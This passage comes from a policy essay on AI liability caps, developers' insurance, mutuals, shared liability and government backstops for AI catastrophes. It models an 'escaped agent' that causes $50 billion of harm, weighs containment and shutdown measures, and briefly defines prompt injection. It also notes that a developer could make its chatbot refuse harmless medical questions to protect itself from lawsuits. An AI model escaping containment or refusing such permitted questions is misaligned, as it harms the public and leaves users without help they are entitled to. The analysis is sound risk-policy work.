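| OpenAI | Valued at $1.25 trillion | Yes | Probably, if investors would still fund it |
| Mistral | Valued at about $6 billion (mid-2025) | Perhaps | No |
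| Imbue | Valued at about $1 billion, with revenue below $10 million (mid-2025) | Probably not | No |
| Character.AI | Bid of just over $32 million for its platform | No | No |

### How much insurance adds

Insurance adds very little to what the richest developers could pay. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the amount is disputed, but even $300 million would pay for only 0.6% of a $50 billion catastrophe. Semafor also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

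Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. However, if a developer moves $2 billion of its own money into a captive, victims can't collect any more than before unless the captive buys reinsurance from an outside insurer.

Ordinary policies may also pay nothing after the catastrophes most relevant here. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If an escaped agent disabled a power grid, the developer might therefore have no insurance for the damage. Most policies limit the payment for a single error. Under a $5 million limit per claim, an insurer would pay at most $5 million for one data breach, even if it led to 50 lawsuits.

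Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its prospectus. It wrote that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*), and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's*). Almost all of the money Anthropic has at risk in a catastrophe is therefore its own.

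Insurance can matter much more to a small firm. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. A company with $32 million of assets and a $50 million policy could pay up to $82 million if the policy covered the accident, which is still far below a $1 billion cap.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Most business insurance policies predate the wide use of generative AI and do not mention it. Insurers call the resulting risk "silent AI", because a policy might cover an accident involving AI that nobody considered when writing it. Courts tend to resolve ambiguous wording in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to add explicit exclusions.

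More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. An exclusion proposed by W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, would remove cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a patient sues a clinic over a missed tumour and alleges that the clinic relied on AI to read the scan. Under this wording, the insurer could refuse to pay even if a doctor had read the scan without AI.

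Insurers that have permission to use an exclusion won't necessarily use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. Insurers do have reason to be cautious, though, because the number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and the losses vary enormously. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong information, while Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books.

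An analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. CSIS reports that cover was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for the other 90. Some of the gaps are unsurprising, since employment insurance, for example, is not meant to pay patent claims. Product liability and general liability policies still usually cover physical injury and property damage from a faulty AI system.

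In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed map of 55 AI threats and 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that some insurers advertise cover for particular failures, such as false statements by a chatbot or a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. The map relies on insurers' public statements, so it can't show which claims they would pay. Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few models as the clearest new problem for insurers, because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once.

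These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they could also increase the claims against developers. Suppose a logistics company's AI agent causes an explosion that does $200 million of damage, and the company has $10 million of assets and no insurance for AI. The victims would have a strong reason to sue the developer for the other $190 million. A legal cap would therefore become more valuable to a rich developer as its customers lost their insurance.

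### What a $1 billion cap changes for firms of different sizes

In the earlier example, an escaped agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. Stronger containment (measure B) halves that chance and costs $20 million a year. The table shows how much B would save a developer in expected damages under strict liability, depending on how much the developer could pay. It leaves out insurance.

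| Most the developer could pay | Yearly saving from B without a cap | Yearly saving with a $1 billion cap | Does the cap stop it buying B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 million | $80,000 | $80,000 | No, it wouldn't buy B anyway |
| $1 billion | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | No, it wouldn't buy B anyway |
| $5 billion | $12.5 million | $2.5 million | No, it wouldn't buy B anyway |
| $30 billion | $75 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
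| $131 billion | $125 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

The claim that a cap changes little is therefore right only for the smaller firms. For the firm that could pay $5 billion, the cap reduces what victims would receive by $4 billion but does not change whether the firm buys B. It might change whether the firm buys cheaper measures. If B cost $5 million a year, for example, the firm would buy it without a cap but not with one.

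The same figures are also a problem for Trout's case for a high cap, because the $40 billion in the earlier example is less than a third of the cash that Anthropic reported before its share sale. For a developer with that much money, the cap would reduce B's annual saving from $125 million to $100 million. The developer would still buy B, but might refuse a more expensive measure.

Rich developers might also be able to limit their liability without a new law. Shareholders, including parent companies, generally don't have to pay a company's debts. Suppose a developer with $130 billion puts its riskiest agent in a subsidiary with $500 million. If a court holds only the subsidiary liable for a $50 billion catastrophe, victims can collect at most $500 million. They could try to show that the parent was itself responsible, which would be easier if it had trained the model or decided to release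 it.

For the same reason, an owner's fortune doesn't necessarily protect victims. Trout suggests that xAI was less likely than other start-ups to be judgment-proof, partly because Elon Musk backed it. Musk could choose to put more money into the company after an accident, but victims generally couldn't force him to.

### Whether such large companies respond to liability

Trout originally thought that developers' inability to pay for the largest harms was the main distortion in their incentives, but was surprised to conclude in the later article that other problems, mainly overconfidence and the race to build more capable models, were probably as serious or worse. Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

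The doubt is reasonable, but the thought experiment tells us little about a cap. A company that could already pay $20 billion would lose the same amount after an accident whether or not the law made it hold the cash beforehand, whereas a cap would change the amount it loses. To judge a cap, we need to ask whether these executives would act differently if the most their companies could owe fell from $50 billion to $1 billion.

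The race between developers still makes the answer uncertain. Suppose a developer expects to earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model three months early, and the early release adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe. Full liability adds $250 million to its expected costs, so it releases the model early with or without a cap. But the same developer might buy stronger containment for $20 million if this didn't delay the release. Liability is therefore more likely to influence cheap safety measures than decisions that could make a company lose its lead.

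### The prospect of a government rescue

Governments might also limit a developer's losses because they depend on the developer. Trout calls the resulting loss of incentive "charity hazard". It requires a catastrophe large enough to force the government to respond, and an industry it considers too important to let fail. Trout thinks the first condition is already met and the second is becoming more likely, as both main American parties increasingly treat AI as essential to the economy and national security.

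The government could rescue a developer indirectly by paying for the emergency response, compensating victims itself, or offering the developer cheap loans and new contracts. If a catastrophe caused $50 billion of harm and the government spent $5 billion on relief and never recovered the money, the developer would bear at most $45 billion.

However, a rescue is much less certain than a legal cap and can be very costly for shareholders. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company. Trout also notes that a disaster might turn the public against AI and lead to stricter regulation, which would make a generous rescue less likely.

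The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 shows that a large company can pay many times its legal cap and stay in business. Federal law at the time capped liability for economic and certain other damages from such a spill at $75 million, but BP agreed not to rely on that limit. In 2018, BP put its total costs at about $65 billion, including clean-up costs and penalties, to which the cap did not apply. Trout looked briefly at the case and found that government charity had been quite limited, though BP and its partners did rely on federal emergency services.

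### Toxic emissions after a Supreme Court ruling

A few natural experiments show what happens when the law changes how much a company can lose. The closest to a liability cap for a rich developer is *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Many of these parents could afford the clean-up, so the ruling protected money that would otherwise have been at risk.

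Akey and Appel (2021) studied the ruling's effects in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts held a parent company liable if it controlled its subsidiary, while others already used a stricter test. The ruling therefore gave new protection to parents in some parts of the country and changed little in others. Akey and Appel compared the toxic emissions that subsidiaries' plants reported in both areas, before and after the ruling.

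Emissions rose 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, relative to other subsidiaries. The increase seemed to come from lower investment in pollution controls rather than from higher production. The effect varied with how close firms were to insolvency and how they paid their executives.

This is good evidence that solvent companies take less care when the law limits what they can lose, but the effect was fairly small, perhaps because environmental regulators still limited pollution and the subsidiaries remained liable themselves. A $1 billion cap on a $50 billion catastrophe would remove 98% of a rich developer's liability, so the response might be larger. But a plant that spends less on pollution controls saves money every year and pollutes more almost immediately, while a developer that spends less on containment might see no difference for decades.

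### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Texas moved in the opposite direction in 2001, when it began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds. Producers have to plug their old wells so that oil and salt water don't leak into groundwater, but a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state to pay. Under the new rule, most had to buy a bond of $25,000, $50,000 or $250,000, depending on how many wells they had. If a producer failed to clean up, the company that sold the bond would pay the state up to that amount.

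Boomhower (2019) measured the rule's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licence, so the rule reached otherwise similar firms in different months. This let Boomhower separate the rule's effects from those of changes in the oil price or the weather.

About 6% of producers left the industry immediately. They were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 5% on average. The largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, did not change their production. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply.

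The difference between large and small producers fits the theory of judgment-proof firms. Large producers could already pay for their wells, so the bond hardly affected them. Small producers had been able to leave part of the cost to the state. For an AI start-up that could pay only $32 million, a bond or compulsory insurance might therefore improve safety in a way that removing a liability cap could not.

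Some of the improvement in Texas came from careless firms leaving, so it doesn't show how much more care the remaining firms took. The risk was also much easier to price than the risk from AI. Bond sellers knew roughly what it cost to plug a well and could look at a producer's past violations, but no AI developer has a record of past catastrophes. Requiring a high bond from AI developers might force out careful start-ups along with careless ones, because neither the seller nor the government could easily tell them apart.

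### Malpractice caps and patient safety

The largest body of research on damage caps concerns medical malpractice. Many American states limit what patients can receive for "non-economic" harm such as pain and suffering, often to a few hundred thousand dollars, but patients can usually recover all their medical costs and lost earnings. Hospitals make many mistakes every year, so researchers can compare error rates between states. They have reached different conclusions.

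In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) compared American births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their malpractice laws with births in states that didn't. Caps on non-economic damages increased complications of labour and the use of procedures, with caesarean sections rising by about 5%. This would make sense if the fear of a lawsuit had sometimes kept doctors from operating for money or convenience.

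Currie and MacLeod also studied a reform that can increase a doctor's exposure. Under the old rule of joint and several liability, a patient could collect all their damages from a wealthy hospital even if the doctor was mostly at fault. When states limited this rule, doctors had to bear more of the cost of their mistakes, and complications and procedures then fell. Both results suggest that doctors took more care when they had more to lose personally.

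In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) reached a similar conclusion about hospitals. They studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, using hospital records of preventable errors such as infections and surgical instruments left inside patients. Error rates in these states rose gradually over several years relative to states that didn't adopt caps. Even errors that seldom lead to lawsuits became more common, which suggests that hospitals had become less careful in general. With only five states adopting caps, though, it is hard to rule out that other differences between the two groups of states explain the rise.

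Results from military hospitals suggest the opposite. Active-duty members of the American armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment in these hospitals, but their family members could. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference, along with the closure of hospitals on some bases, which moved patients to civilian hospitals where everyone could sue. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

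Doctors in civilian hospitals may therefore order extra tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, without making patients any safer. An AI developer could do something similar by making its chatbot refuse harmless medical questions. But a military doctor doesn't normally pay damages even when a patient can sue, because the patient sues the government, so immunity removed a smaller personal risk than it might seem. The study also can't rule out harms too small or too rare for it to detect.

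These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate how much care doctors provide from how careful they are. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might order an unnecessary scan and also count the surgical instruments twice. Protection from lawsuits could save money on scans while making dangerous errors more common. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also differ in the patients, legal rules and kinds of harm they cover.

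Insurance makes the malpractice evidence harder to apply to AI. Most doctors have insurance that pays their damages, and their premiums often depend more on their speciality and location than on their own record. A cap may therefore save their insurers money without much changing what the doctors expect to lose. A rich AI developer has almost no insurance for a catastrophe, so a cap would protect its own money. This is a reason to expect the developer to respond more strongly to a cap than an insured doctor would.

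### Why these studies can't predict the effect on catastrophes

The pollution and oil studies give good reason to think that companies respond to how much they can lose, and the malpractice studies give weaker support. All of these studies concern harms that happen often enough to be counted. No study has measured how a cap affects companies' precautions against an event that has never happened.

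A cap's effect on the risk of catastrophe would be almost impossible to measure from accidents alone. If ten developers each had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, we would expect one about every 20 years. If a cap raised each developer's risk by 9%, the top of Akey and Appel's range, we would expect one about every 18 years. Even if the cap doubled the risk, researchers might have to wait decades to notice.

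Hospitals and oil producers also learn from experience what happens when they are careless. A hospital that stops counting its surgical instruments will soon face complaints, and an oil producer may receive several fines for leaking wells. An AI developer could cut its spending on containment, go ten years without an accident, and conclude that the earlier spending was wasted. It might therefore respond less to liability than hospitals and oil producers do, or it might respond strongly to a cap because its lawyers can calculate the maximum loss more easily than its engineers can estimate the risk.

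Researchers could instead measure precautions, such as how long developers test a model before release or how many people they employ to work on containment. They would still need a comparison group. Texas provided one because its bond rule took effect at different times for thousands of oil producers. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they sell the same models nationwide, so a cap in one state could affect how they build models for every other state.

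## Who pays above the cap, and whether they police the risk

A developer whose liability is capped at $1 billion has little financial reason to prevent a $50 billion catastrophe, but anyone who has agreed to pay the other $49 billion has a strong one. If the catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, that party's expected loss is $245 million a year. Stronger containment (measure B) would reduce this by $122.5 million, and a shutdown system (measure D) would reduce it by $200 million.

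The payer doesn't run the developer's systems, so it has to get the developer to buy these measures. It could refuse to cover a developer without them, or charge less to one that has them. B costs $20 million a year and saves the capped developer only $2.5 million in expected damages, so the developer will buy B if its yearly charge falls by more than $17.5 million, one-seventh of what B saves the payer. It will buy D if the charge falls by more than $15 million. In principle, the payer could restore the incentive that the cap removed and still save much more than it gives up in charges.

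### When insurance reduces harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out when insurers police risk in practice. Insurance creates moral hazard, but an insurer's efforts to control its losses can make a firm more careful. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, harm falls overall, which Trout calls a "net regulatory effect".

How much good an insurer can do depends on how careful the firm would be without insurance. A firm that could pay for all the harm it might cause, and that judged the risk correctly, would already have the right incentives, so insurance could only weaken them. An insurer has more to correct if the firm is judgment-proof, overconfident or racing its competitors, or if its liability cap is low.

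The insurer then has to use its power, whether by inspecting its clients, varying their premiums, refusing cover to those without certain safeguards, or paying for safety research. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them about 30% safer.

Insurers work harder to reduce risk when they have a lot at stake with a few clients. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Competition can weaken this incentive. If an insurer spends $5 million helping a developer improve its containment, a rival can offer the safer developer a lower premium the next year, and the first insurer never recovers its money.

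Trout therefore favours a single specialist insurer for frontier developers. This has a drawback under negligence, because courts usually compare a firm's precautions with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce its payouts by keeping normal practice lax. Under strict liability it would have no reason to do so.

### What happened in cyber insurance

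Some doubt that insurers will make much of this effort. Trout summarises examples, collected by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or failed to control moral hazard. Some insurers helped their clients avoid liability without reducing harm, for example by encouraging box-ticking or hiding information. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be good at preventing losses.

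Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, base their case on cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked, and would charge less to companies that adopted them. The market did grow, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company saves little by improving its security.

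Insurers rely mainly on questionnaires to judge a client's security. A company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be even harder to assess. Companies have reasons to hide failures, and insurers may avoid keeping detailed records of incidents because victims' lawyers could use them in court.

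CSIS describes the same problem, drawing on an assessment by the Geneva Association. Insurers can't see which AI models their clients run, or whether those clients have the safeguards they claim. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims.

Trout replies that an insurer can require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. Some cyber insurers now require multi-factor authentication, and an AI insurer could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well. In 2017, claims and legal costs came to only 32.4% of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion.

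This shows that insurers stayed profitable, not that their clients became safer. An insurer can profit by charging every client the average price, which gives none of them a reason to become safer, and Trout accepts that the totals are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual clients. Many cyber insurers have also protected themselves by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, so they have no financial reason to prevent catastrophes of those kinds.

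Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to replace questionnaires with direct tests. Underwriters would measure how well a client's agents perform, hire people to attack them, and repeat the tests during the policy. The proposal doesn't depend on a long history of claims, which would soon go out of date as models improve. It seems well suited to ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. Tests are much less likely to show whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% or 0.1%. The fair annual price for covering $49 billion would be $245 million at 0.5% and $49 million at 0.1%.

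### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The closest test of whether risk-based pricing prevents accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at gas stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to carry at least $1 million of coverage for the costs of a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide it. Such funds typically charged about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and got most of their money from a fuel tax.

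By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. At one large insurer, yearly premiums in 2004 ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year earlier. Another insurer refused to cover a typical 1975 system, which had bare steel tanks and no corrosion protection.

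| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, as federal technical standards tightened and many stations closed, but they fell furthest in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the other half came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan's stations were no more likely to close than Illinois's, but the ones that closed had been more likely to leak.

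Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks than its neighbours, so it had more room to improve. The estimate of 3,000 assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the switch prevented about 2,000.

Only one state in this study made the switch. Installation dates are missing for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, and nobody recorded how well owners maintained their tanks. Owners with private insurance also had a new reason to hide leaks, because at one insurer a reported leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, since inspectors would probably find the leak and the fine for not reporting one was $11,000 a day. They called for similar studies in the nine other states that had since closed their funds.

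The result is still good evidence that a flat price leads to more accidents than a price based on risk, at least when the insurer can see the risk. A tank's age and material predict leaks well, and each state had hundreds of leaks a year that insurers could learn from. Insurers have no equally simple way to measure how likely an AI agent is to escape.

The tank market also suggests that insurance can influence firms that penalties don't deter. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that small firms can escape fines by declaring bankruptcy. A premium is due before anything goes wrong, so an AI start-up couldn't avoid it in the same way.

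### Four possible payers

Private insurers can't cover a $49 billion excess loss today, so the main proposals would have other developers or the government pay it. The proposals differ in whether the payer sets a price before an accident and whether that price is lower for more careful developers.

| Arrangement | Who pays the excess loss | How the payer sets the price | What the payer monitors |
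|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | Developers, through an insurer they own | Premiums in advance, which can depend on inspections | Members' safety practices |
| Shared residual liability | The other developers, after the accident | A formula based on measures such as computing power and revenue | Whatever the developers agree to check |
| Terrorism-style backstop | Insurers and the government | No federal charge in advance, but surcharges on policies afterwards | Insurers watch their own share, and the government does little |
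| Compulsory government indemnity | The government | A fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates | The level of risk, through a regular survey |

### A mutual owned by the developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. They pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to watch one another. They also understand their own industry better than an outside insurer does. Trout notes that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators.

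The leading example is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators realised that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades each operator, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and NEIL uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

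INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but federal regulators can revoke an operator's licence if that fails. INPO once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulators. Trout considers the industry an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

It is unclear how much credit the mutual deserves. Operators already had liability insurance in 1979, from a pool of ordinary insurers that also inspected plants, and the accident happened anyway. Mutuals may work better than such pools, but operators may also have become more careful because the accident had frightened them and regulators had become stricter. NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of lost power, whereas the excess loss from an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on strangers.

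An AI mutual would have one advantage over a nuclear one because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose five equal developers owned a mutual that could pay all their excess losses. If one of them bought B, the mutual's expected claims would fall by $122.5 million a year. That developer's share of the saving would be $24.5 million, so it would buy B even if the mutual charged every member the same. With 95 equal members, its share would be only $1.3 million, and the mutual would have to offer it a discount to buy B.

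A mutual this large is a long way off, since each member would owe $9.8 billion after a single catastrophe. Trout suggests a law requiring the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. Developers couldn't use their own captives to meet the requirement. They would have to form a mutual, or the government would make ordinary insurers form a pool, which would probably charge more.

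With $2 billion at stake, the mutual would save only $5 million a year from B and nothing from D, because the catastrophe would cost far more than $2 billion with or without D. Savings on claims alone would therefore not justify requiring either measure. The members might still require them to protect the industry's reputation, as reactor operators did. Trout and colleagues propose a developers' mutual for the largest risks, alongside catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

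### Making other developers pay

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the other developers pay what a bankrupt developer can't. If a developer worth $3 billion caused the $50 billion catastrophe, it would pay $3 billion and the rest of the industry would owe the remaining $47 billion. Friedman models this on state guaranty funds in the US, through which the surviving insurers pay the claims of one that fails.

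This would give rich developers a strong reason to watch start-ups. The start-up wouldn't buy B itself because it has too little to lose, but B would save the rest of the industry $117.5 million a year. If four other developers shared that saving equally, each would save more than $29 million, so any one of them would gain by paying the whole $20 million for the start-up's containment. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on common practices and perhaps form mutuals.

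Developers might also use safety agreements to keep competitors out of the market. Friedman suggests exempting these agreements from antitrust law to remove any doubt about whether they are legal, but an exemption would make it harder to stop developers from abusing them.

Moral hazard would be limited if the developer at fault had to pay everything it could before the others paid anything. However, Friedman worries that this could destroy a company doing valuable safety work, and considers having the others start paying at a fixed amount instead. If that amount were $1 billion, the developer at fault would have the same weak incentive as under a $1 billion cap. One of Friedman's possible remedies is to treat the others' payments as a loan that the developer must repay over time. Full repayment would put most of a rich developer's money back at risk.

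Each company's share of the bill would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and revenue from AI. These mostly reflect size, so a developer that bought containment and a shutdown system would owe as much after a competitor's accident as a careless developer of the same size.

The nuclear industry's experience is also discouraging. Reactor operators have shared the cost of large accidents since 1975, but Trout points out that they didn't set up an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. Companies seem to find it easier to ignore a payment they may never owe than a premium they pay every year.

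### A backstop like the one for terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, the premium for each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Congress responded to the shortage of cover with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and promises federal help with very large losses. Under the version that Congress passed in 2019:

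- an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the Act covers;
- the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%;
- the government pays nothing unless the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in a year, and neither it nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above $100 billion;
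- the Treasury must recover some of its spending through surcharges on commercial policies, unless insurers' own share of the losses was very large, and it collects 140% of the amount it has to recover;
- the programme expires at the end of 2027.

Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of relevant premiums faces $6 billion of claims after an attack. It pays the first $1 billion and 20% of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $2 billion. The government pays the other $4 billion.

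This is less generous to insurers than a stop-loss limit, because they keep a share of each further dollar of losses up to the $100 billion ceiling. In an AI version, suppose an insurer covers the $49 billion above a developer's cap, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses beyond the first $5 billion. The insurer would then pay $13.8 billion after the catastrophe. The table shows how much each safety measure would save the insurer in expected claims.

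| Measure | Yearly saving to the insurer without a backstop | Yearly saving with the backstop |
|---|---|---|
| B: containment | $122.5 million | $34.5 million |
| D: shutdown system | $200 million | $40 million |

The insurer would still gain by getting the developer to buy either measure, but it would have to pass on about half of its saving, instead of one-seventh, to make B worthwhile. It would also have less reason to pay for inspections. Medicare's repayment of drug plans' largest costs weakened insurers' incentives in a similar way.

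The government charges nothing in advance for its terrorism insurance backstop, and the surcharges afterwards fall on businesses that had nothing to do with the attack. This is easier to defend for terrorism than for AI, because a business that buys terrorism insurance is a potential victim, while a developer that benefited from an AI backstop might have caused the catastrophe.

Governments also find it hard to enforce conditions after a disaster. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that state tank funds didn't always use their power to withhold money from owners who had broken the rules. Owners and legislators saw the payments as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have delayed the clean-up. A government that had promised to compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe could hardly refuse because the developer had skipped a test, so it would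 have to check that developers were following the rules before an accident happened.

Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers have asked for a federal backstop, but it isn't clear which attacks the government would count as catastrophic or what it would want in return. The argument for settling these questions early is that panic can make a disaster worse. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They recommend that the federal office involved in the terrorism programme commission studies of possible AI catastrophes.

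### A compulsory government indemnity

Under Trout's 2024 proposal for a government insurer of last resort, any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and on how likely experts thought various disasters were.

The government would get these estimates by regularly surveying independent experts and the developers, perhaps once a year. Developers know the most about their own models, but they also have the most to gain from understating the danger. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

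Each expert answers a question, such as whether the yearly chance of a particular disaster is above or below 0.1%, and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The main part of the score for an answer is

*log (share of experts who gave the answer ÷ average share that experts predicted)*

Suppose 40% of experts answer "above", but the average prediction was that 25% would. Each expert who answers "above" scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47. The other 60% answer "below", against an average prediction of 75%, so they each score log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.22.

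This scoring gives experts a reason to answer honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what other informed people think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect "above" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and therefore to score best. This works only if the expert believes most of the others are answering honestly too.

Developers also have a motive to understate the risk, because lower estimates mean lower fees. An estimate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%, for example, would cut a fair fee by four-fifths. Trout suggests making the rewards for honesty much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, a developer that understated the risk would reduce only its competitors' fees.

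Collusion could defeat this safeguard. If every developer agreed to understate the risk, each would pay less because of the others' answers. They could also collect larger rewards by all answering "below" while predicting that few people would, which would make "below" look surprisingly common and earn a high score. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers, and a large majority of independent experts among the respondents. But the more the survey relies on outsiders, the less it gains from what developers know about their own unreleased models.

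The fee's effect also depends on the survey's questions. Trout's example question is about the risk from "an AI trained on compute x". If every question were like this, a developer with excellent containment would pay the same fee as a careless one with a model of the same size. The fee would discourage developers from training larger models, but would do little to make them buy B or D unless the experts also judged each company's safeguards.

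Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research. The government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

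### When the victims carry the excess

If a cap comes with none of these arrangements, the victims bear the loss above it. If the $49 billion fell equally on ten million households, each would lose $4,900 in the catastrophe, an expected loss of $24.50 a year. Containment would be worth $12.25 a year to each household and $122.5 million a year to all of them together. No household would hire an engineer to inspect the developer to save $12.25 a year, and ten million households can't easily negotiate with the developer as a group.

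The people who pay for losses above the cap can vote for candidates who will regulate the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff think regulation is the only realistic way to change how companies protect their models, and want governments to start requiring audits, tests and reports of harm now. But a regulator wouldn't bear those losses, so it would need some other reason to be strict, such as pressure from voters.

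### Losses that no state could pay

Some catastrophes would be too large for any of these payers to cover. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 trillion. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Even a rich government would struggle to compensate people for a loss of this size, especially if the disaster had also reduced its tax revenue.

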